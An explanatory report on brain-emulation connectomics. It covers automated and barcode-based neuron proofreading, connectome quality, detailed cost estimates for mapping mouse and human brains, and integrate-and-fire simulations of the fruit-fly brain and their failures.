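Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia built PATHFINDER so that people would have fewer errors to fix. It starts with a volume in which each neuron is split into many fragments, and lists possible ways to join them. A classifier then checks whether each proposed shape looks like part of a real neuron. According to *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), the classifier receives 8,192 points from the surface of a fibre, all within 10 micrometres of a chosen centre. It was trained on real axons and on false ones that engineers made by sticking two axons together. PATHFINDER searches for the combination of fragments with the most plausible shapes.

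The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex that people had already proofread. It made 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon, counting merges and splits together, or about one every 1.3 millimetres. In the hippocampus block with the missing slices, a different program averaged only 108 micrometres between errors. The tissue and microscopes differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the developers' claim that PATHFINDER reduced errors tenfold. The classifier learned from 1,795 axons in the same volume, so it may do worse on tissue that another laboratory has stained and imaged.

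In 2026 Rieger and colleagues reduced the error rate a little further, to 0.76 per millimetre. They trained a generative model called MoGen to produce artificial neuron fragments and used these for 10% of the classifier's examples of false merges. Training entirely on artificial fragments made the classifier much worse.

The improvement of 4.4% sounds small, but Januszewski and Rieger equate it with 157 person-years of work on a whole mouse brain. Nobody has measured that saving. It comes from this calculation:

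300,000 person-years ÷ 84 × 0.044 ≈ 157 person-years

The 300,000 is the lower end of a 2023 estimate for proofreading a mouse brain with older software. The 84 is the largest speed-up that PATHFINDER's developers claim over such estimates. If both numbers are right, about 3,400 person-years of work would remain, nearly 80 times as much as the male fly took.

Even that may be optimistic. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of axon. If the figure is four kilometres and the rest of the brain is similar, PATHFINDER would leave about 1.5 billion errors in a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. In 3,400 person-years, proofreaders could spend about 16 seconds on each error, so they would have to skip most of them or let other software fix them.

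### Software that proofreads

Some programs already do part of the proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes one that learned from people's earlier corrections to the male fly reconstruction. Its ranking of proposed joins could have provided 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure for 20% of the effort. The program also attached about 200,000 fragments to neurons without human review. For mammals, *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) presents software that looks for errors in the three-dimensional shapes of neurons.

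General-purpose AI models might also be able to do this work. In *ConnectomeBench* (2025), language models that accept images were surprisingly good at recognising types of fragment and repairing splits, but did poorly on merges. Those models are now at least a year old, and image reasoning has improved quickly since, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released a much larger collection of 716,485 expert decisions from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies, and used it to train a specialised model on both cell shapes and microscope images. According to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026), the collection's test set has 24,203 merge decisions from flies and 22,094 from mice, but only 54 from zebrafish and 60 from humans, so a good score on human merges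 would be weak evidence that software can proofread a human brain.

### Protein barcodes: PRISM

Better software still has to infer a neuron's identity from its shape. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, labels the neurons instead. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to carry genes for 18 protein tags into a living brain. Each infected neuron makes a random combination of the tags, which spread through its axon and dendrites and act as a barcode. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes, excluding the case with no tags. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell.

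Park and colleagues injected the viruses into a mouse's hippocampus and waited at least three weeks before killing the animal. They expanded slices of the brain fivefold and stained them with antibodies that attach to the tags. A light microscope can separate only a few colours at a time, so they took 12 rounds of images and stripped out the antibodies between many of the rounds. They also stained five synaptic proteins. The final volume was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

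The volume contained 298 cell bodies, of which 146 had at least one tag. About 80% of the tagged cells had a barcode that no other cell in the volume shared. Most of the rest had only one tag.

The main result was that software could follow a labelled neuron about eight times as far before making an error as it could in single-colour images of the same tissue. The comparison was not with electron microscopy, so it doesn't show that PRISM traces neurons better than PATHFINDER does. Longer runs also don't reduce labour proportionally. In one test of the segmentation step, a standardised measure of run length rose fourfold, but the number of edits needed fell only from 1,466 to 690.

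Another program then used the barcodes to reconnect fragments. In the region where Park and colleagues tested it, the split-error score fell from 0.144 to 0.057, while the merge-error score rose from 0.010 to 0.029. The program made many correct joins but also some false ones. It bridged small gaps in the real images. For larger gaps, the researchers relied on simulations, which suggested that barcodes could reconnect fibres across hundreds of micrometres, although more cells share a barcode as the search area grows.

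PRISM has not yet produced a dense connectome of any tissue. About half the cells in the pilot had no barcode, and the voxels measured 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, too coarse to trace every thin axon. Park and colleagues propose greater expansion and a stain that shows all the cells. They also calculate that 30 tags, which allow about a billion combinations, could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. The viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron and deliver the tags evenly.

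In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) predicted that E11 Bio's approach could yield a whole mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the expected cost. The pilot would have to grow about 50,000-fold to cover a mouse brain. Payne planned to increase the volume tenfold each year, which would be just fast enough to meet the five-year target if nothing went wrong.

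PRISM's more basic limitation for human emulation is that neurons must make the tags while they are alive, so the method cannot help with an already preserved brain. A person who wanted their brain barcoded would need gene therapy throughout it before death, and nobody has shown that this would be safe or reach enough cells.

### When a connectome is good enough

Proofreaders estimate quality from samples, since no team checks every voxel. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert reviewed 500 neurons of one common type and found merges in six. Three other types had such dense branches that the team reviewed only ten cells of each, and two experts disagreed about three of the cells. Estimates of accuracy are therefore least certain for the neurons that are hardest to trace.

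A common measure of progress is the share of synapses that belong to sufficiently reconstructed neurons rather than loose fragments. Teams can raise this share efficiently by starting with the largest fragments. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, proofreaders worked through loose fragments with more than 100 output connections, in order of size. The share can be high even when many small twigs remain unattached, and it is a poor guide to whether the large pieces contain merges.

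*Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking simple statistics of the whole wiring diagram as people correct errors. Some of these statistics gradually approach a stable value, so a team could stop when further edits barely change them, without needing a perfect map for comparison. But a statistic for the whole network can stabilize while individual cells are still traced incorrectly.

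Losing 11% of synapses may be acceptable if the question is statistical. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* reports groups of eight neurons in which every pair is connected. Random errors would have had to corrupt at least 94% of the connections to produce such groups, so the 11% loss cannot explain them.

Studies of particular circuits need only some cells to be traced accurately. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, people corrected every neuron whose outgoing connections the researchers wanted to study, and NEURD corrected the receiving neurons. This division makes sense because axons are thinner than dendrites and harder to trace.

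An emulation has to run the whole network, so its builders can't limit it to the neurons they trust. At PATHFINDER's error rate, an axon with 40 millimetres of branches would contain about 30 errors before proofreading. Some would remove a small branch without noticeably affecting the animal's brain function, and others would join two cells with different functions. Nobody knows how many errors of either kind a mammalian emulation could tolerate. Modellers could study the question in a smaller animal by adding errors to a finished fly connectome and measuring how many it takes to change the model's behaviour.

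## What scanning a mouse or human brain would cost

Published estimates of the cost of a complete map of a mouse brain range from about $10 million to more than $20 billion, mainly because researchers disagree about how much proofreading people will still have to do. For a human brain, estimates for the scanning alone range from about $1 billion to several hundred billion dollars, and the low figures assume a microscope that nobody has built.

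### What each neuron has cost so far

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. Both figures are in 2025 dollars and include preparing and slicing the tissue, imaging it, tracing the neurons and proofreading, but not recording the living animal's brain activity or building a model from the map. At those rates, the total is about $5 million for the worm's 302 neurons and $14 million for a fish with 140,000. The researchers combined images of several worms, so the worm map doesn't represent a single individual.

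The same researchers' launch post, *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, attributes the fall to faster electron microscopes, automated tissue handling and better software. Tracing by hand took about 11.2 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions. For Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a zebrafish connectome made with Harvard University and Google, proofreaders expect to spend about 35 person-years on roughly 140,000 neurons, or half an hour each. If a proofreader costs $100,000 a year, or $50 an hour, the labour comes to $25 per neuron. That leaves $75 for everything else, which makes the $100 figure believable.

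A price per neuron is a poor guide to the cost of scanning larger brains, because neurons are much more densely packed in a fish larva than in a mammal. A mouse brain has about 12 times as much tissue per neuron as a fish larva's, and a human brain about 24 times as much, so each mammalian neuron takes longer to image and has longer fibres to check.

Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. The cost halved about every five years from 1986 to 2025, but it would have to halve every nine months to reach $1 by 2030.

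### What a mouse connectome would cost

Most recent discussion starts from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research. It recommends aiming for a complete mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. The prices below are Wellcome's, as Payne and Schons report them in their Asimov Press essay.

| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
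| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

The total is $8 billion to $22 billion. Schons gives the whole project up to 17 years, so some of the steps must overlap.

The proofreading estimate is fairly plausible. Wellcome puts the work at about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology, which implies a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. That is nearly three hours for each of the 70 million neurons, a little less than the 3.5 hours per neuron that proofreaders needed for the human sample. But Google's researchers started from a figure three times as high when they calculated the savings from their newer software, so even the amount of work required before those savings is uncertain by a factor of three.

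Two figures in Payne's account are inconsistent with the others. Proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years would cost $14 billion to $30 billion, not the $7 billion to $21 billion given. Payne also says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but its share is between about 86% and 95% when segmentation is included. The second discrepancy matters because $800 million for segmentation would by itself rule out a $100 million connectome.

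Earlier estimates were much lower. Connectomics researchers calculated that electron microscopes with parallel beams could image a mouse brain for under $100 million, though they thought the cost of tracing was too uncertain to predict. They also hoped that a light microscope could identify the two cells at each synapse from molecular labels, for under $10 million in total. Their cheapest idea was to have connected neurons exchange DNA barcodes and then sequence the barcodes in bulk, without any imaging, for between $100,000 and $1 million. Sequencing has since become good at showing which regions a neuron's axon reaches. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has mapped detailed connections for only hundreds of neurons, because barcodes are hard to deliver to synapses and to read there.

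In 2021 Ngai, of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought researchers could "grind through a whole mouse brain" in a decade or two with the technology of the time, according to the Simons Foundation (2021). Four years later, Schons argued in the Asimov Press essay that the work could take about five years and $100 million.

The next table converts each budget into dollars per neuron. The last column shows how much proofreading that money would buy at $50 an hour if the project spent it on nothing else.

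| Estimate for a mouse | Total | Per neuron | Proofreading time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 technology | $8–22 billion | $114–316 | 2.3–6.3 hours |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, budget threshold | $1 billion | $14 | 17 minutes |
| Asimov Press (Schons) | $100 million | $1.40 | under 2 minutes |
| Payne, lowest figure for later brains | $10 million | $0.14 | 10 seconds |

For a mouse connectome to cost $1 billion, mapping each neuron would have to cost about a seventh of what it now costs in zebrafish, even though mouse neurons are much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues also list a first mouse connectome among the projects that $100 million or more could pay for, so their materials allow for a cost anywhere from $100 million to $1 billion.

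### Where the savings would come from

Schons's estimate relies on expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's protein barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER software. Replacing one part of Wellcome's budget at a time shows how much the cost depends on each.

Faster proofreading would provide most of the saving needed to bring the estimate down to $1 billion. PATHFINDER's developers claim a speed-up of up to 84 times, which would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million. If that speed-up held across a whole brain, and imaging and segmentation stayed at their old prices, the project would cost $1.1–1.35 billion.

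Reaching $100 million from there also requires cheaper imaging and computing. Payne expects light microscopy of expanded tissue to match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, and more efficient software to cut the cost of segmentation by a factor of 10 to 100. If both predictions are right, the mouse brain would cost between about $110 million and $360 million. The lower figure is close to Schons's, but reaching it would require every saving to be near the favourable end of its range.

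Schons's own number for PATHFINDER points to a higher price. The Asimov Press essay gives its proofreading speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours at that speed:

5 × 10¹¹ µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour ≈ 7.4 million hours ≈ 3,700 person-years

If these are hours of human work, which would fit the developers' other estimates, the labour would cost about $370 million. Finishing in five years would take about 740 full-time proofreaders. Schons's $100 million figure therefore holds only if barcodes or newer software remove most of the work that PATHFINDER leaves.

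Automation could make proofreading much cheaper. Collins and colleagues describe another program, RoboEM, whose developers estimated that its computing cost 400 times less than paying people for annotation of similar accuracy. At that ratio, Wellcome's proofreading budget would fall to between $18 million and $53 million. But both RoboEM and the human annotators made mistakes, and RoboEM's developers did not test it on anything as large as a whole brain. An estimate of around $1 billion can rely on methods that already work on small volumes. Lowering it to $100 million would also require barcoding or automated proofreading to work at a scale that nobody has tried.

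### Imaging a human brain with electron microscopes

The estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues of four years for twenty 91-beam microscopes to image a mouse brain amounts to 80 microscope-years, or 80 years of work for one machine. People sometimes repeat this figure as if the scan had already happened, but it is a projection. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume:

80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

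An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. The cheapest instruments in that range are not 91-beam machines. Collins and colleagues give a price of about $4 million for the 61-beam model that imaged the human sample. If a 91-beam machine also cost $4 million and lasted five years, the calculation would be:

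192,000 ÷ 5 = 38,400 microscopes

38,400 × ($4 million + $4 million) ≈ $307 billion

At $10 million per machine, the total would be $768 billion. Both totals are well above the $100 billion that Zanichelli and colleagues use as the budget threshold for a human connectome. To image the brain for $100 billion, a project would have to buy each 91-beam microscope for about $1.3 million and spend the same amount maintaining it.

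Cheaper machines may suit the job better. The beam-deflection microscopes that Collins and colleagues describe cost about $500,000 each, and one would take about 490,000 years to scan a human brain. Finishing in five years would therefore take 98,000 microscopes and cost about $98 billion, including upkeep. That agrees with an estimate of the order of $100 billion, but it doesn't cover tracing the neurons in the scans. The microscopes are refitted versions of an existing model, and their speed is a projection.

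Renting microscope time would be far more expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues put the hourly cost of an advanced electron microscope at $1,000 to $5,000, depending partly on how much of the time it is in use. At those rates, 192,000 years of work would cost $1.7 trillion to $8.4 trillion. A factory running its machines day and night should pay much less per hour, but the gap suggests that purchase and maintenance are not the full cost.

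### Imaging a human brain with expansion microscopy

The low cost estimates start from LICONN, the expansion method that allowed researchers to trace every neuron in a small block of mouse brain. Scanning a human brain at LICONN's original speed would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But Zanichelli and colleagues argue that faster optics could image the same kind of tissue. The ExA-SPIM microscope records voxels 56 times as fast. A machine with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution would need about 16,000 microscope-years, a twelfth of the figure for 91-beam electron microscopes.

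Collins and colleagues give prices of $104,000 to $300,000 for fast light-sheet microscopes. Finishing the scan in one year would take 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each. Spreading the work over five years would take 3,200 microscopes and cost $0.8 billion, or $1.6 billion if maintenance again costs as much as the purchase. Much of the difference between a $1 billion scan and a $4 billion scan therefore depends on whether the project uses its microscopes for their full working lives.

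No existing microscope has both the speed and the resolution. In the expanded gel, ExA-SPIM's voxels are at best 1,000 by 1,000 by 2,500 nanometres, while LICONN's are about 155 by 155 by 414. A new microscope would have to match ExA-SPIM's speed with voxels about 250 times smaller in volume. Sharper lenses usually have a smaller field of view, so the microscope has to move more often, and each smaller voxel contains fewer glowing molecules to detect. The alternative is to leave ExA-SPIM as it is and expand the tissue about 100-fold, but the strongest protocols that Zanichelli and colleagues cite reach only 40-fold or somewhat more.

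Other hypothetical designs give a similar range of prices. Scanning a human brain in five years would take about $0.7 billion worth of the layer-dissolving microscopes that Collins and colleagues considered, or $7.8 billion worth of their fastest conventional light-sheet design, with 24-fold expansion. Neither figure includes maintenance, and each design combines a real microscope with an expansion method that its builders did not use. Even so, the estimates suggest that the microscopes for an expansion scan could cost a few billion dollars, if somebody solves the problems of resolution and of cutting the tissue.

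### Labour, storage and repeated staining

Microscopes are only part of the cost of a scan. The table assumes a five-year project, technicians at $100,000 a year and hard disks at $11 per terabyte, the 2023 price that Collins and colleagues use.

| Cost for one human brain | 91-beam electron microscopes | Hypothetical expansion microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes and maintenance | $307 billion | $1.6 billion |
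| Technicians | $19 billion | $0.09–1.5 billion |
| Disks for uncompressed images | $26 billion | $11 billion |
| Disks after 128-fold compression | $0.2 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Microscopes and maintenance for 12 rounds of imaging | does not apply | $19 billion |

The costs in the electron microscopy column include one technician per microscope. Slicing adds comparatively little to the cost. According to Collins and colleagues, 200 automated slicing machines with wide blades could cut up a human brain in 11.4 years, so about 460 could do it in five.

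The lower labour figure for expansion microscopy is based on a technician spending an hour and a half on each of 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Existing protocols typically start with sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so each block would become about 17 sections. If every section took as long to handle as a whole block, labour would cost nearly as much as the microscopes. Robots could do some of this work, but the project would have to pay for them. Antibodies, gels and laboratory space would cost extra in either case, and a human brain expanded 16-fold in each dimension would fill about five cubic metres.

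Repeated staining has a larger effect. Each round of labels needs another pass under the microscope, and E11 Bio used 12 rounds in its pilot. Twelve full-resolution passes over a human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years, the same as electron microscopy, although the machines are much cheaper. A project might save time by imaging some labels more coarsely than the wiring. Nobody can say how many rounds would be needed until someone establishes which molecules an emulation requires.

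Without compression, the disks in the expansion case would cost several times as much as the microscopes. The project would have to compress images as they came in, but the 128-fold method has worked on electron microscope images, not on multicolour images of expanded tissue.

Storage estimates also depend on whether the project buys disks or rents space. Collins and colleagues calculate that bare disks for a mouse brain would cost about $943,000, based on their smaller estimate of 86 petabytes. Disks for a full exabyte would cost $11 million. Payne reports that cloud storage for a mouse brain would cost more than $1 billion. Renting space for an exabyte at $20 per terabyte a month costs $240 million a year, so the total would pass $1 billion in the fifth year.

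### The cost of tracing a human brain

None of the human estimates so far includes the cost of turning the images into a connectome. If alignment and segmentation cost as much per cubic millimetre as in Wellcome's mouse budget, they would come to $1.9 trillion for a human brain. The savings Payne predicts would reduce that to between $19 billion and $190 billion, still far more than the cheap scan.

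Proofreading would cost even more. At the pace of the human sample, a human brain would need 150 million person-years of proofreading, which would cost $15 trillion at $100,000 per person-year. An 84-fold speed-up would cut this to about $180 billion. Cheaper microscopes would therefore make little difference to the total unless software also took over nearly all the proofreading.

The $100 billion threshold is $1.16 per neuron. If the entire sum went to proofreaders paid $50 an hour, they could spend 84 seconds on each neuron. The project would also have to pay for preparing and imaging the brain, so they would have much less time than that. People could check samples and difficult cases, but not every neuron.

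Tracing is also the cost most likely to fall quickly, because better software can reduce it without new factories. In 2024, Collins and colleagues thought an expansion-based human connectome might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but called this highly uncertain. They thought one made with electron microscopes was unlikely for a very long time, and advised looking into X-ray methods before investing heavily in either expansion or electron microscopy.

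### First brains and later brains

Some costs fall mainly on the first project. Researchers have to develop the staining and cutting methods, design the microscopes and train the tracing software. They would also want to scan whole mouse brains before risking a human one, since they couldn't go back and label a molecule they had missed. Later projects could reuse most of this work. Measuring the rules by which neurons respond and learn is a separate expense, but those rules might also carry over from one brain to another.

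Each new brain has to be fixed, cut, stained and imaged, and its data has to be processed, stored and, where still necessary, proofread. Payne separates these recurring costs from those of development and equipment, and predicts that once the field has paid for the latter, each further mouse connectome might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million.

The same reasoning works less well for human brains. Forty beam-deflection microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, and a larger set could image several before wearing out. But even the cheap human scan would use up the five-year lives of 3,200 microscopes. A second person's brain would need another 3,200, so the microscopes would be a recurring cost. Mass production might make them cheaper, and a faster design would reduce the number needed.

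Zanichelli and colleagues point out that studying memory requires connectomes from several mice, because experience changes each animal's wiring differently. Uploading a person would require a connectome of that person's own brain.

### Who pays for the work

Zanichelli and colleagues put global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, averaged over the past 20 years, much of it in small academic grants. They compare this to 1% of the NIH's annual budget. The figure depends on a narrow definition of basic neuroscience, because research on brain diseases receives many times more. The average also doesn't show what funders spent in 2025 or 2026.

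Spending on emulation itself is much smaller. If fewer than 500 people work directly on it and each costs $100,000 a year, their salaries come to less than $50 million a year. A $1 billion mouse connectome would then cost more than 20 years of those salaries, or two years of the whole basic neuroscience budget as Zanichelli and colleagues define it.

Several kinds of institution fund this work. The NIH supports large mapping projects through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which is testing whether a whole mouse connectome is feasible. Philanthropists fund E11 Bio, and the Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues. The zebrafish project is a collaboration between a private research campus, a university and a technology company. Janelia is also inviting outside laboratories to help with proofreading and to use the data before publication, as long as they submit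 no papers based on it before December 2027.

Wellcome expects only a handful of centres in the world to image whole mouse brains, while many more could share the software work. Zanichelli and colleagues think the scale will probably require a large central facility, and recommend specialised start-ups and non-profit research organisations with reliable long-term funding. They expect a successful mouse emulation to persuade funders to pay for a human one.

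Until then, they favour smaller animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a small fish's, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 per neuron, mapping a zebrafish larva would cost about $14 million, so most of that budget would go on recording activity, testing which biological details matter, and building the model.

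## Turning a wiring diagram into a running model

To simulate a connectome, modellers need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and a value for every parameter in those equations. Microscope images supply only a few of these values. Modellers take the rest from experiments on other cells, fit them to recordings, or guess them.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The most obvious gap is the strength of each connection. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a connectome gives the number of synapses between two cells, but not each synapse's strength, its signal delay, or the receiving cell's electrical properties. Modellers usually assume that ten synapses have twice the effect of five. Real synapses differ in how much neurotransmitter they release and how many receptors they have, so the assumption can be badly wrong for a particular pair of cells.

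The types and numbers of a neuron's ion channels affect how easily it fires and whether it fires steadily or in bursts. Electron microscopes miss most of this detail and tend to miss the electrical links at gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues also list glia among the parts whose importance for emulation is still poorly understood.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides, that change how groups of neurons respond. Eve Marder's work on lobsters, cited in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, showed that the same small network can produce very different behaviour depending on which neuromodulators are present. Hunger and sleep change the brain's chemistry in similar ways, and a standard scan records almost none of this chemistry.

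Finally, a scan made at one moment does not show the rules by which synapses change. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades and still cannot emulate its brain. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information.

### The integrate-and-fire equation

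The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, charge leaks away so that the voltage drifts back to its resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

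dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g increases by w whenever a spike arrives, where w = ± n × 0.275 mV

- *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, and *V* is its resting value, −52 mV.
- *g* is the input still acting on the neuron, also in millivolts.
- *T* is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds and leaks away.
- *τ* is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly an input fades.
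- *n* is the number of synapses in the connection, and *w* is the connection's weight. The sign is plus if the sending neuron is excitatory and minus if it is inhibitory.

The neuron fires when *v* passes −45 mV. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV, *g* returns to zero, and the neuron does not respond to any input for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next cell.

Suppose that neuron A connects to neuron B through 100 excitatory synapses, so that *w* is 27.5 mV. B is at rest when a first spike from A takes effect, and a second takes effect 3 milliseconds later. In steps of one millisecond, B's voltage changes like this:

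| Time (ms) | g at start (mV) | Change in v (mV) | v at end (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 27.5 | +1.38 | −50.6 |
| 1–2 | 22.0 | +1.03 | −49.6 |
| 2–3 | 17.6 | +0.76 | −48.8 |
| 3–4 | 14.1 + 27.5 = 41.6 | +1.92 | −46.9 |
| 4–5 | 33.3 | +1.41 | −45.5 |
| 5–6 | 26.6 | +1.01 | −44.5, so B fires |

The first change in *v* is 27.5 ÷ 20 = 1.38 mV. By the second step, *g* has fallen by a fifth, to 22.0, and *v* is 1.38 mV above rest, so the change is (22.0 − 1.38) ÷ 20 = 1.03 mV. Working models use steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, which would put B's spike slightly after 6 milliseconds.

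Solving the equations shows that a single spike raises B's voltage by at most 0.157 × *w*, or 4.3 mV here, which is less than the 7 mV B needs to fire. A connection would need at least 162 synapses for one spike to make a resting neuron fire. Few connections are that large, so most neurons in the model fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

### A whole fly brain with one fitted number

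Shiu and colleagues gave these same values to all 127,400 neurons in their version of the fly connectome. They based each connection's weight on its synapse count and its sign on the neurotransmitter that software predicted from the images. They counted neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. They also counted dopamine, octopamine and serotonin neurons as excitatory, which is a crude way to treat neuromodulators.

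They fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly feeds through.

The model's neurons don't fire without input, so the researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random moments at a chosen average rate, and ran 30 one-second simulations. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did, including MN9 and other motor neurons used in feeding. MN9's response is weak evidence for the model, because the fitted number was chosen to produce it. In a more convincing control experiment, the researchers shuffled the weights among the connections and made the sugar neurons fire at 100 spikes a second. MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations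 with the shuffled weights, but in every simulation with the real ones.

They then tested predictions in living flies. In the largest test, they used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate 106 types of cell one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false positive.

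Some of the other predictions were surprising. For example, earlier work suggested that taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed MN9, though not completely when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments in flies matched the model. Activating the neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water but did not stop them from responding to strong sugar water.

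The researchers also tested the circuit that a fly uses to clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but in the model only the first group activated it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone would not have revealed the difference. In the model, it arises because the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons.

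The researchers could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the screen of 106 cell types, 58 predictions remain, of which 84% agreed. Троицкий вариант points out that both percentages concern feeding and grooming, and neither measures how accurately the model emulates a fly.

For these circuits, whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory matters more than its exact strength. Raising the fitted number by 30% reduced accuracy from 91% to 88%. Lowering it by 30% reduced accuracy to 85%, though the researchers also strengthened the sensory input to compensate. Raising or lowering the strength of inhibition by half had a similarly small effect. Treating glutamate as excitatory rather than inhibitory did much more harm. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

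### Where the fly model fails

The model's wrong predictions have identifiable causes. A cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis in real flies but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by reducing that neuron's inhibition of others. In the model, every neuron is silent until driven, so there is no inhibition to reduce. The model also got a cell type called Usnea wrong. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, flies fed as poorly as they did when the cells were silenced, which suggests that Usnea works partly through chemicals the model omits.

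*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equations and values to another fly connectome, with 172,433 neurons. It tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using success criteria written in advance, and seven passed. A pathway generally carried a signal if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses.

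One of the failures shows the effect of leaving out gap junctions. A large neuron called the giant fibre makes a startled fly jump. In the animal, it drives the jump muscle's motor neuron through both gap junctions and chemical synapses. The map contains only the 13 chemical synapses, and the signal did not get through in the model. The signal got through after Minnick and colleagues manually added a connection equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side.

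The model also got smell wrong. An odour normally activates 5 to 10% of a fly's Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells for learning. In the model, any odour activated about 68% of them. Some of the excitation that the model assigns to chemical synapses probably passes through electrical ones in the animal, and the model treated each chemical synapse as full-strength. Reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original value, a change nobody could have worked out from the wiring diagram alone, brought the response close to the normal range.

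### How much detail each neuron needs

Modellers can replace the point neuron with a more biologically realistic model. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues for the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute one millisecond of a neuron's activity.

| Neuron model | What it tracks | Operations per ms | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4–40 | Basic spiking |
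| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable | 10–40, or thousands at high accuracy | Bursts and other firing patterns |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and the opening of ion channels | Hundreds to over 1,000 | Realistic spike shapes |
| Several compartments | Voltage and channels in each part of the cell | Rises with the number of compartments | Signals within dendrites |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model has separate equations for the sodium, potassium and leak currents that produce a spike. A compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, so a distant dendrite can have a different voltage from the cell body. This matters because some dendrites produce their own local spikes, which lets one neuron combine its inputs in ways a point neuron cannot. Some models have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations.

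The right choice depends partly on the use. Someone testing a drug that blocks a sodium channel needs a model with sodium channels, while someone asking which neurons carry a taste signal may not. Simple models also have fewer numbers to get wrong. A five-compartment neuron with four kinds of channel in each compartment has 20 channel densities to set, which comes to 1.4 billion for the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Giving all neurons of a type the same values would greatly reduce that number but erase the differences between individual cells. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) adds that large, detailed spiking models are hard to fit to an individual because of their size and many assumptions.

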